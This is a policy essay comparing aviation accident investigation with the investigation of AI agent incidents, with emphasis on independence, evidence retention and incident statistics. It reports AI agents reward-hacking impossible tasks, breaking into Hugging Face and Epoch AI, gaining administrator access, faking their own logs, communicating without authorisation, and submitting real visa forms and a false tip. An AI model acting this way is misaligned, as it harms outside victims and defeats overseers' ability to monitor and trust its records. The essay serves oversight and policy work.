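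Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA). The authority produces a preliminary factual report within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If it misses the 12-month deadline, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary.

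*Investigating aircraft accidents, incidents*, in Trinidad and Tobago Newsday, explains that regulators cannot investigate accidents because they are part of the safety chain themselves. An FAA inquiry into Flight 514, for example, would have had to find fault with the FAA itself.

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the US Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated the NTSB from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that no agency can investigate properly unless it is entirely separate from the agencies it may have to criticise. The separation took effect in April 1975, while the NTSB was still investigating Flight 514. The president appoints the board's five members for fixed terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one political party.

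Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which dates from 1915, is still part of the Department for Transport. Its chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary, and the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator, has no say over its work. Few people in aviation doubt the AAIB's independence, which suggests that an investigator's control over its questions, evidence and published report matters more than where it sits in government.

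Regulation 996/2010 put the principles of Annex 13 into European Union law, as EASA's *Understanding aircraft accident investigations* notes. The regulation gives investigators immediate access to the site, the wreckage and the recorders, even when a prosecutor is also investigating. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than safety investigation, though a court can order disclosure if it finds the benefits outweigh the harm to safety.

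None of this guarantees independence when the state itself may be responsible. In 2026 ICAO acknowledged concerns that some recent investigations into accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference might not be independent. Its remedies include handing the investigation to another state or a regional body and inviting outside observers.

### Borrowing experts from the companies involved

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and cannot employ a specialist on every engine and flight computer, so it uses a "party system". Organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident supply technical experts. The FAA takes part by right, and the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union usually join. NTSB staff lead the working groups, and lawyers and insurers may not take part. Each party can submit its own proposed findings, but the board alone decides the probable cause.

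Critics say the system lets companies shape the findings, because the people who know a part best often work for the company with the most to lose from a lawsuit over it. RAND gave the same warning around 2000 in a study the NTSB commissioned, and recommended that the board draw more on universities and independent laboratories.

The crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed 132 people, is evidence both for involving the manufacturer in an investigation and for not letting it decide the cause. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots' use of the rudder, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command because a valve jammed. A crucial clue came from a Boeing engineer, who noticed in test data that the valve could jam in a way that reversed the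 rudder. The investigators might have taken much longer to find the fault without Boeing's help, but the crew might have been blamed if Boeing had made the decision.

The NTSB can also punish a party that misuses its position. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal California crash involving the company's driver-assistance software, after Tesla published its own account of the evidence. Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a door panel that blew out of a 737 in flight, because a Boeing executive had discussed unreleased details with journalists.

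US law removes one reason for parties to fight over the NTSB's conclusions. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the matters it covers. The NTSB's regulations apply the ban to the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, while courts can admit the investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can therefore show a jury the investigators' measurements of a valve, but not the board's finding on whether the valve caused the accident. The protection is partial, since a company facing a lawsuit still cares which facts go into the record.

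### Recorders and wreckage

The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, heading and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation. Investigators use them to compare what the aircraft did with what the crew believed was happening. US rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage and all records until the NTSB takes custody. Before then, people may disturb the wreckage only to rescue survivors or to protect the wreckage or the public.

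Wreckage can provide evidence that recorders can't. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, many suspected a bomb or a missile. Divers and trawlers recovered more than 95 percent of the aircraft, and investigators rebuilt a large part of the fuselage in a hangar. The damage showed that the centre fuel tank had exploded. After four years, the NTSB reported that it still could not say for certain what had ignited the vapour in the tank.

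Evidence is also easy to lose. The voice recorder on the 737 that lost its door panel in January 2024 kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress required recorders that keep 25 hours.

### The evidence an AI agent leaves

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than an aircraft, provided that somebody keeps it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted aviation's study of human error into a framework for working out why an agent went wrong. They look for three types of cause:

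- **System factors** are choices in building the agent, including its training data, the training method, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that fails or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out an action properly. The authors do not claim that agents think as people do.

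In Anthropic's visa form incident, the practice form's failure to load and the model's access to the live internet were both contextual factors. Treating the real form as an acceptable substitute looks like an error of understanding or decision-making. Whether the model's training had rewarded finishing a task regardless of the consequences is a question about the system, and only Anthropic has the evidence to answer it.

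Some of the evidence has a rough equivalent in an aircraft accident:

| Aircraft accident | AI agent incident | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Log of tool calls, outputs and times | What happened, and in what order |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works | Why the agent may have acted as it did |
| Charts and clearances | System prompt, user's prompts, web pages the agent read | What information the agent had |
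| Wreckage | The exact model version, its settings and the scaffolding | Whether the fault lies in the system and could recur |
| Design and maintenance records | Training data, training methods and change logs | Where the fault came from |

The chain of thought is the most tempting evidence to rely on, but it needs the most care. Ezell and his co-authors note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. Cockpit recordings have a similar limit because pilots don't say everything they think, though pilots rarely speak for an investigator's benefit.

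Under one proposal, a developer's incident report would identify the exact model version and the tools, and include redacted logs. The developer would keep the complete logs, the training records and the state of each tool before and after the event in case investigators ask for them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations keep at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls and the queries to any document-search system.

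Deciding how long to keep complete logs is harder, because they can contain users' private messages. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a breach of its usage rules, while some business customers could arrange for no storage. Those terms covered customers, not internal tests, but if a 30-day limit had applied to the false murder tip, the transcript would have been deleted well before Anthropic found it on day 72. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an event needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Because companies often discover incidents late, the default would need to be many months long to be much use.

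### Why replaying a model may not reproduce the event

An engineer can put a suspect valve on a test bench, but giving a model the same task again may not reproduce the failure. Microsoft warns that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. One different pick can lead an agent to open a different file, which changes everything that follows.

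Suppose an agent took 1,000 steps and a rerun has a 99.9 percent chance of matching the original at each step. The chance that it matches at every step is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If the chance per step is 99 percent, it falls to about 0.004 percent. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random picks, helps a lot, but large models run on many processors at once, which can cause small rounding differences that change a close choice.

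The surroundings change as well, since a website may have new content or a tool may have been updated. In the Hugging Face breach, each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others, so replaying one agent faithfully would mean replaying all of them.

Reruns are still useful for estimating how often a model does something. If a behaviour appears in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They can then change one condition, such as allowing the agent to give up, and see whether the rate falls. Investigators therefore need the logs to establish what happened and the original model to test explanations of why it happened.

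### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The most thorough public investigation of an AI incident so far examined the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) itself announced the review and had its board's Safety and Security Committee oversee it. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done on its own network and Hugging Face's. It also asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour.

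METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The parties agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

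| Investigator | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own systems, models, training records and staff | It was investigating itself |
| CrowdStrike | Evidence from OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI engaged it as an adviser |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers | Seven agreed questions; no use of the main model |
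| Hugging Face | Records from its own servers | No access to the agents' reasoning |

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that this set had gaps, and OpenAI then supplied a much broader set of 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board. METR revised its report substantially as a result. It later traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that its transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. This was a good check, but it was possible only because OpenAI chose to share more transcripts, and under different management the report might have rested on the first 285.

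#### What the investigators concluded

METR attributed about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The attack grew out of a test in which many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on a shared software server, and pooled their efforts. They could already work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the transcript check.

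OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns in the models' behaviour:

- reward hacking, which means earning a high score in an unintended way
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- the adoption of goals from other agents

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 percent were among those 198. OpenAI also found that probing of the test infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

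The two accounts agree on most points but differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident, while METR thinks the agents focused more on the scorer than on stealing answers. This difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them. A clear explanation of the scoring, or an acceptable way to give up, might stop them. OpenAI's statement that there was no "safe exit" from difficult tasks suggests that it accepts at least part of this argument.

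#### What they could not settle

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This preserved the model and kept it from doing more harm, but METR had no access to it, so METR couldn't test its explanations by running the model under different conditions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. That is plausible, but no outside investigator has confirmed it.

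Some of the evidence was unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained commands or results that agents had faked. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the record but could not rule it out, whereas an aircraft's crew can stop a flight recorder but can't rewrite what it has recorded.

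The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. METR caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR found no deliberate deception but acknowledged that it could not exclude it. An accident investigator would not let the crew's colleagues summarise the cockpit tapes without checking a good sample by hand, and METR found it difficult to check the model's analysis this way.

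The biggest gap concerns people. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call response team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the software server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The company conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and Axios used that admission for its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

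An accident investigator would press hardest on why nobody connected these warnings, but that question was outside METR's remit. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its own processes, so the company alone was examining the most embarrassing part of the story. The framework from Ezell and his colleagues would not have helped much here either. Its three types of factor concern the agent and its surroundings, whereas the aviation scheme that influenced it has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation as a whole.

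METR was also open about its dependence on OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information, and it let METR publish only 30 of more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, with paraphrases for some of the rest. METR said it mentioned every important redaction. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged in a footnote that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced its judgment during drafting and editing. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure because its investigations don't depend on invitations from manufacturers such as Boeing.

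The report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. In aviation, a report published that early would be preliminary, and the authority would have to follow it with a final report or publicly explain the delay each year. METR wrote more analysis than a preliminary report usually contains, but nobody has to produce a final report on the Hugging Face breach.

### Who investigates under the AI laws

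The EU, California and New York laws would not have required an investigation like METR's. The table compares them with US aviation and the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026.

| Regime | Who looks for the cause | Evidence that someone must keep | Investigator from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | NTSB, with help from the parties | Wreckage, recorders and records, until the NTSB takes custody | Required |
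| EU, Article 55 and the Code | The developer | Incident records, for at least five years | Possible; the AI Office can examine a model or appoint experts |
| EU, Article 73 | The provider | The system, unaltered by any investigation until authorities know; automatic logs, usually for at least six months | Possible; the national authority can investigate |
| California | Nobody specified | No rule specific to incidents | Not required |
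| New York | Nobody specified | Depends on the new office's rules | Not required |
| Federal guidance | The company | Voluntary collection and retention | Recommends partnering with independent auditors and evaluators |

The EU has the strongest powers to investigate. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it suspects a breach of the rules or wants to look into systemic risk. It could use this power after a serious incident to conduct something close to an independent investigation. But as GovAI points out, the EU's reporting rules don't require an outside investigation of any incident.

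Article 73's rule on evidence is useful, but it leaves open whether a company may change a system to stop ongoing harm before preserving the evidence. Standard Intelligence, which sells compliance services, advises customers to capture the evidence before they roll back a model or change any settings, unless the system is actively causing harm. The exception is sensible, and the article probably allows it, because its wording concerns alterations made during an investigation rather than an emergency shutdown.

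In California and New York, the prospect of a lawsuit could force a company to preserve evidence even where the AI laws don't, since US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected to be sued. But that duty depends on someone having a claim worth bringing, and nobody is likely to sue over a near miss.

Every outside body in the table that could investigate an AI incident can also impose penalties or help to obtain them. These bodies would ask whether the developer broke the law, which is a legitimate question but a different one from how to prevent the next incident. A developer's lawyers will prepare engineers very differently for an interview about breaking the law than for one about prevention. The FAA had this problem with its reporting programme in 1975.

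### Proposals for independent AI investigators

Proposals to investigate reported AI incidents properly predate the summer's breaches. In an earlier report to the British government, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued that investigating the root causes of major incidents could yield lessons across sectors. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) went further and called for a legally mandated regime for AI incidents that threaten national security, comparing frontier AI with aviation and civilian nuclear power. That regime would cover AI systems after deployment, so it might well have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

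In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara draws lessons from that breach. Kara asks lawmakers to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and to specify what data developers must preserve. Two other proposals would directly help investigators. More reliable attribution of agents would show whose agent did something, which Hugging Face didn't know when it announced the attack. A trial of safe harbours would protect companies that report early and frankly. Kara also wants developers to fix the failures and share the lessons.

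According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that investigating an incident properly requires being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts. Its own work at OpenAI was one of the quick ones, in which it had the transcripts and interviews but not the model or the training data.

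The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has also argued for independent AI investigators. The best reason for this is that a developer cannot credibly judge its own management, as the unanswered questions about May and June show. A permanent body could also compare incidents at competing companies, which would never show each other their logs. With legal powers, it could investigate without worrying about whether the next company would let it in.

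#### Expertise and cost

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a government agency would struggle to match their pay. Aviation has the same difficulty and deals with it through the party system. An AI body could likewise take engineers from the developer, the victim and a rival company, keep the decision for itself, and use groups such as METR for independent analysis. The criticism that parties shape the findings would be stronger for AI, though, because there are few developers and nearly all of them compete directly. Using AI models to read the evidence would help a small staff do more, but an investigator should at least use a model from a developer other than the one under investigation.

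The cost looks manageable. If a full inquiry needed ten times the computing METR used, ten inquiries a year would cost about $40 million at the same prices. Congress gives the NTSB roughly $140 million a year to cover all kinds of transport. Experiments that retrain a large model could cost far more, so the body would have to choose its cases carefully, and most events would never get a full inquiry.

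#### Trade secrets and security

Developers treat their training methods as some of their most valuable secrets, and OpenAI removed details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. Developers also have reason to worry about giving secrets to an agency whose staff may later join a competitor. But aircraft manufacturers already give the NTSB confidential designs. US law limits the board's disclosure of trade secrets but lets it release them when necessary to protect health and safety. Unlike in METR's arrangement, the agency decides what the public needs to know.

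The security objection is more serious. A model's weights are easier to steal than an aircraft, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. A detailed account of how agents broke into a company could also teach others to do it. Investigators could reduce the first risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did and as Ezell and his co-authors suggest. They could reduce the second by withholding technical details until the affected companies had repaired the flaws, although the public would then have to take part of the analysis on trust. These measures are imperfect, but the same risks exist when a company investigates alone and publishes its own account, as OpenAI did.

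#### Can companies do this without a law?

Some people think the market will produce good investigations without legislation. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory and Epoch each published an account in November, though no regulator had asked them to. Neely thinks each company's certainty that the other would publish encouraged candour more than any statute, and he expects regulation to grow out of such documents, as it did after private bodies began inspecting ships and electrical goods.

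He concedes that two reports are limited evidence. The mechanism also needs a victim that notices the attack and is willing to speak. Epoch and Hugging Face did both, but the Philadelphia police learned of their false tip only because Anthropic told them. When the only victim is the developer's own internal network, the developer has no reason to fear a second account from an outside victim.

The United States has tried an NTSB-style board for computer security, but without a basis in statute. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, with members from government and industry. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, but in 2024 it published a report that called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone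 companies.

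## What reports can and cannot show when they are added up

An investigation explains one event. An authority that collects reports for several years will also want to know whether the same failure keeps happening and whether failures are becoming more common, and these questions need different evidence.

A single report can show that a hazard exists. In 2023 NASA alerted the FAA about the Gipper radio beacon in Chicago's airspace. The FAA checked and found that a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart disagreed about which way waiting aircraft should circle there. The error existed regardless of how many pilots had noticed it.

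Finding a pattern requires several reports with something in common. Before Flight 514 crashed, for example, the FAA and one airline held warnings about the phrase "cleared for the approach." Anyone who had put those warnings together could have suspected that the phrase was a problem without knowing how many flights had received it.

Judging whether flying is getting safer requires a rate, which is the number of events divided by exposure (the amount of activity, such as flights or hours). Calculating that rate means estimating how many events nobody reported, a task for which voluntary reports are weakest.

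### What ASRS's numbers leave out

The FAA advises against using reports to ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system, to work out "distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, and some groups in aviation are much keener to report than others. People also report what they think happened, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements. Some people file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty, although the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. ASRS therefore probably over-represents mistakes that could make a pilot lose their licence, compared with hazards that break no rule.

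Less than 20 percent of the reports reach the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's *ASRS Database Report Sets* offers ready-made selections on popular topics, each with exactly 50 records, whether the problem is rare or common. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* repeated NASA's caveat about a set on drones, that 50 voluntary reports reveal little about how common a problem is.

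Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including winter weather early in the year, safer flying and people reporting less, and the counts are consistent with all of them. A year later ACSF called its two largest categories, altitude deviations and traffic coming too close, statistically reliable because they had made up about 32 percent of reports for three years running. This is evidence that the mix of reports is stable, but not that the risk is, since the shares would stay the same if reports in every category doubled.

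Analysts can use ASRS reports to learn what can go wrong and under what conditions. Since 2007 NASA has studied reports of aircraft hitting the turbulent air behind other aircraft, recording the spacing, the aircraft types, the runway layout and the consequences. If several crews describe trouble with the same layout, the FAA has a reason to examine it with better data. NASA can also search its reports on behalf of a government agency within two to ten working days. A count of accurate reports of separate events gives a minimum, so 33 such reports mean at least 33 events.

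NASA once tried to measure rates directly by telephoning pilots and asking what had happened on their flights. In a survey, researchers choose who takes part. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) distinguishes random samples, which support conclusions about a whole population, from other samples. Proper sampling deals with the problem of who reports, but it doesn't correct bad records, and the survey still relied on pilots' memories. According to General Aviation News (2009), the reviewers found implausibly large numbers of events and flying hours, many answers rounded to end in 0 or 5, and questions too vague or complicated to follow by phone.

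### The warnings at Reagan airport

Better records existed at Reagan Washington National Airport before a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025. The NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives the counts below, all of which concern aeroplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport.

| Source | Period | Events | Monthly average |
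|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 0.2 |
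| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | Under 0.1 |

The two figures of 85 are a coincidence. The radar figure is a subset of the 15,214.

The 15,214 is less alarming than it sounds. Pilots near Reagan often kept their distance by watching for one another, which the rules allowed, and the radar counts don't show when they were doing so. Many of those encounters were probably routine. The 85 very close ones are harder to explain away, and every one involved an airliner coming in to land. There were 944,179 commercial operations in the period, so this happened about once in every 11,100. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004 percent, but its own counts work out at 0.009 percent.)

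Nobody had combined the evidence because different organisations held different parts of it. PSA, the airline whose jet crashed, had its pilots' reports and collision alerts but not the radar data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme and had no near-miss reports from the area. The FAA had the radar data but had not used it to track these encounters. It monitored all the airport's traffic as a whole, and by that measure Reagan did not stand out.

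Even a correctly calculated rate was misleading. Near Reagan, airliners' collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. But the systems don't issue those instructions below about 900 feet, where airliners on final approach were passing over helicopters. They still give milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half the commercial aircraft using Reagan did not record them.

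Human judgment filtered out more of the warning signs. FAA software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classed none of the 874 as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. A former quality-control specialist told the NTSB that tower managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad".

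Tower staff did use the reports to mark a hotspot where the two aircraft later collided. They also proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. People who knew the airport could see a pattern in the reports. The number of close encounters per thousand landings might have helped them persuade officials who didn't know it.

One objection is that hindsight makes the data look worse, since the FAA monitors hundreds of airports and after any accident somebody can find a slice of the data in which that airport looks bad. I would give this objection more weight if the evidence were a slightly raised average, but two aircraft 200 feet apart vertically are a hazard whatever the average is. The stronger objection is about definitions. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the first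 estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The FAA had no standard definition of "close", and the NTSB has asked it to write one and to publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

### Working out a rate

The same calculation for AI requires invented numbers, because nobody publishes real ones. Suppose a regulator receives 2 reports of AI agents breaking their operators' limits in one year and 20 in the next. Developers ran agents for 1 million hours in the first year and 5 million in the second. Monitoring also improved, so staff noticed 20 percent of these events in the first year and 50 percent in the second, and developers reported everything they noticed.

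| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 20 |
| Share of events noticed | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated events | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 5 million |
| Estimated events per million hours | 10 | 8 |

Reports rose tenfold while the estimated rate fell by a fifth. Dividing reports by hours alone would make the rate appear to double, from 2 to 4 per million hours, so the regulator also has to correct for what staff missed.

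Although the rate fell, the estimated number of events rose from 10 to 40. People whose hospital or bank might be the next target have reason to care about that total.

It also isn't certain that the rate fell. Chance could easily have produced one or five reports instead of two. A standard 95 percent range for the rate is about 1 to 36 per million hours in the first year and about 5 to 12 in the second. Those ranges assume that the share of events noticed is known exactly, which it never is. If staff had noticed 40 percent of events in the second year instead of 50, the rate would have stayed at 10. At 30 percent it would have risen to 13.

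A developer can estimate the share of events its monitoring catches by having a second team read a random selection of transcripts. If that team finds ten events, and the usual monitoring had caught five of them, the monitoring is catching about half. The estimate is too high if both tend to miss the same events.

To do the sum for real agents, a regulator would need to know:

- how many events developers reported, and what counts as one event
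- how many hours agents worked, split by type of use, because an hour of hacking tests is riskier than an hour of sorting email
- what share of events developers noticed
- what share of the events they noticed they went on to report
- whether the definitions or the monitoring changed between the two years

The EU, California and New York laws collect the first item and very little of the rest.

| What the regulator needs | EU | California | New York |
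|---|---|---|---|
| Reported events | Serious incidents | Four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Agent-hours by type of use | Not routinely; the AI Office can ask | No, though a report notes whether the incident involved internal use | As in California, unless the new office asks for more |
| Shares noticed and reported | Not routinely; the AI Office can ask | No | No, unless the new office asks |
| Changes in monitoring | Not routinely; the AI Office can ask | Not as part of incident reports | Not as part of incident reports, unless the new office asks |

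The EU's power to request information matters most here because the AI Office could use it to ask every large developer for the same few figures each year, without a new law.

### California's annual summary

California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027. It could accurately show no critical safety incidents for 2026, because state officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold. Readers would be wrong to take that as a sign of safety.

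Small numbers would not show a trend either. If California averaged two reportable incidents a year and the risk stayed the same, chance alone would still produce four or more in about one year in seven, and none in about one year in seven.

Adding New York's reports would help a little, but the two states cover the same four kinds of incident, and a developer may have to report one event to both. Someone would have to match the reports before adding them up, as NASA does when several people describe the same event.

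In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that reporting systems make it possible to monitor AI's effects after release, and that the purpose of a policy should determine its reporting threshold. A short summary could help find hazards if it described how each incident happened, in as much detail as possible without revealing which of the handful of developers was involved. The state could also give the number of reports that fell below the threshold and the typical delay between an event and its discovery. To monitor how often things go wrong, the summary would need to include agent-hours, which SB 53 does not require developers to report.

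### Public databases of AI incidents

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, already count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, modelled on aviation's incident databases, and is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news story, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the world's news, pick out stories about AI incidents and hazards, and group them.

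Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists hear about and choose to cover. A famous company's chatbot that insults a customer is likely to be included. A hiring tool that rejects qualified people for years may never appear, because the people it rejects don't know why. The false murder tip of July 2026 became news only in October. Press interest also changes over time. After the Hugging Face breach, reporters had more reason to look for stories about rogue agents, so a rise in the count that autumn would be weak evidence that agents had become worse behaved.

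A database like this can still collect examples, as ASRS does. A hospital choosing a transcription tool could look up how similar tools have failed elsewhere, but not how often they fail, because the database has no record of the times they worked.

Adding events up also requires people to agree on how to classify each one. One person might file Anthropic's 20 visa forms under agents exceeding their instructions, another under faulty test environments and a third under false submissions to government. If a database's staff or categories change, its totals change too. ASRS's analysts share one vocabulary, but AI has several competing ones. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Keeping the mandatory list short is probably right, because reporters will fill in seven fields more reliably than 29.

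US work on categories is at an early stage. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and published its findings on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the agency is considering splitting its guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to look at what information organisations should share after an incident, but has set no deadlines.

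That split would suit most events, but the Hugging Face breach belongs on both sides. Even if Hugging Face and OpenAI both reported honestly, their reports could end up in different halves of the statistics, and nobody adding up either half would see that they described one event. Giving both reports the same incident number would fix this with little effort.

### Could AI have better data than aviation?

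However, agents are much easier to measure than pilots. An agent acts through software, so its developer can log every command it gives, every page it opens and how long it runs, without relying on anyone to remember or admit what happened. A developer that charges by usage already records much of the exposure for billing.

Aviation has been moving from reports towards routine measurement. According to the NTSB, the FAA's data-sharing programme, which began in 2007, can draw on radar data from more than 120 million flights and onboard data from more than 32 million. By 2024 it had over 250 participants, including 45 airlines. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and pools the results so an airline can compare its record with the rest of the industry's. PSA measured its safety data per 10,000 flights, a kind of figure AI regulators lack.

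Logs also let people look back. After the collision at Reagan, analysts searched years of radar data for encounters that nobody had thought to count. Anthropic found the false murder tip in a similar way. An authority could also ask a developer to check its routine monitoring against a random sample, as METR checked the coverage of its transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Reading a random sample of transcripts by hand won't work for rare events, though. At 8 events per million hours, a reviewer who read 10,000 hours of agent activity would have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 300 per million hours, nearly forty times the true rate. To expect ten events, reviewers would have to read 1.25 million hours, a quarter of the agents' total in the second year of the example. Developers need software to screen all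 the logs, and people to check both what it flags and a sample of what it passes.

The records also have gaps. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own logs, so any record an agent can alter needs a second copy that the agent can't reach. A log shows what an agent did but not always whether its operator wanted it to, and reviewers who judge that question case by case may repeat what happened to the 874 encounters near Reagan National Airport. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop also worried about sensitive information in such records. Counts of hours and flagged events, however, don't include anyone's messages.

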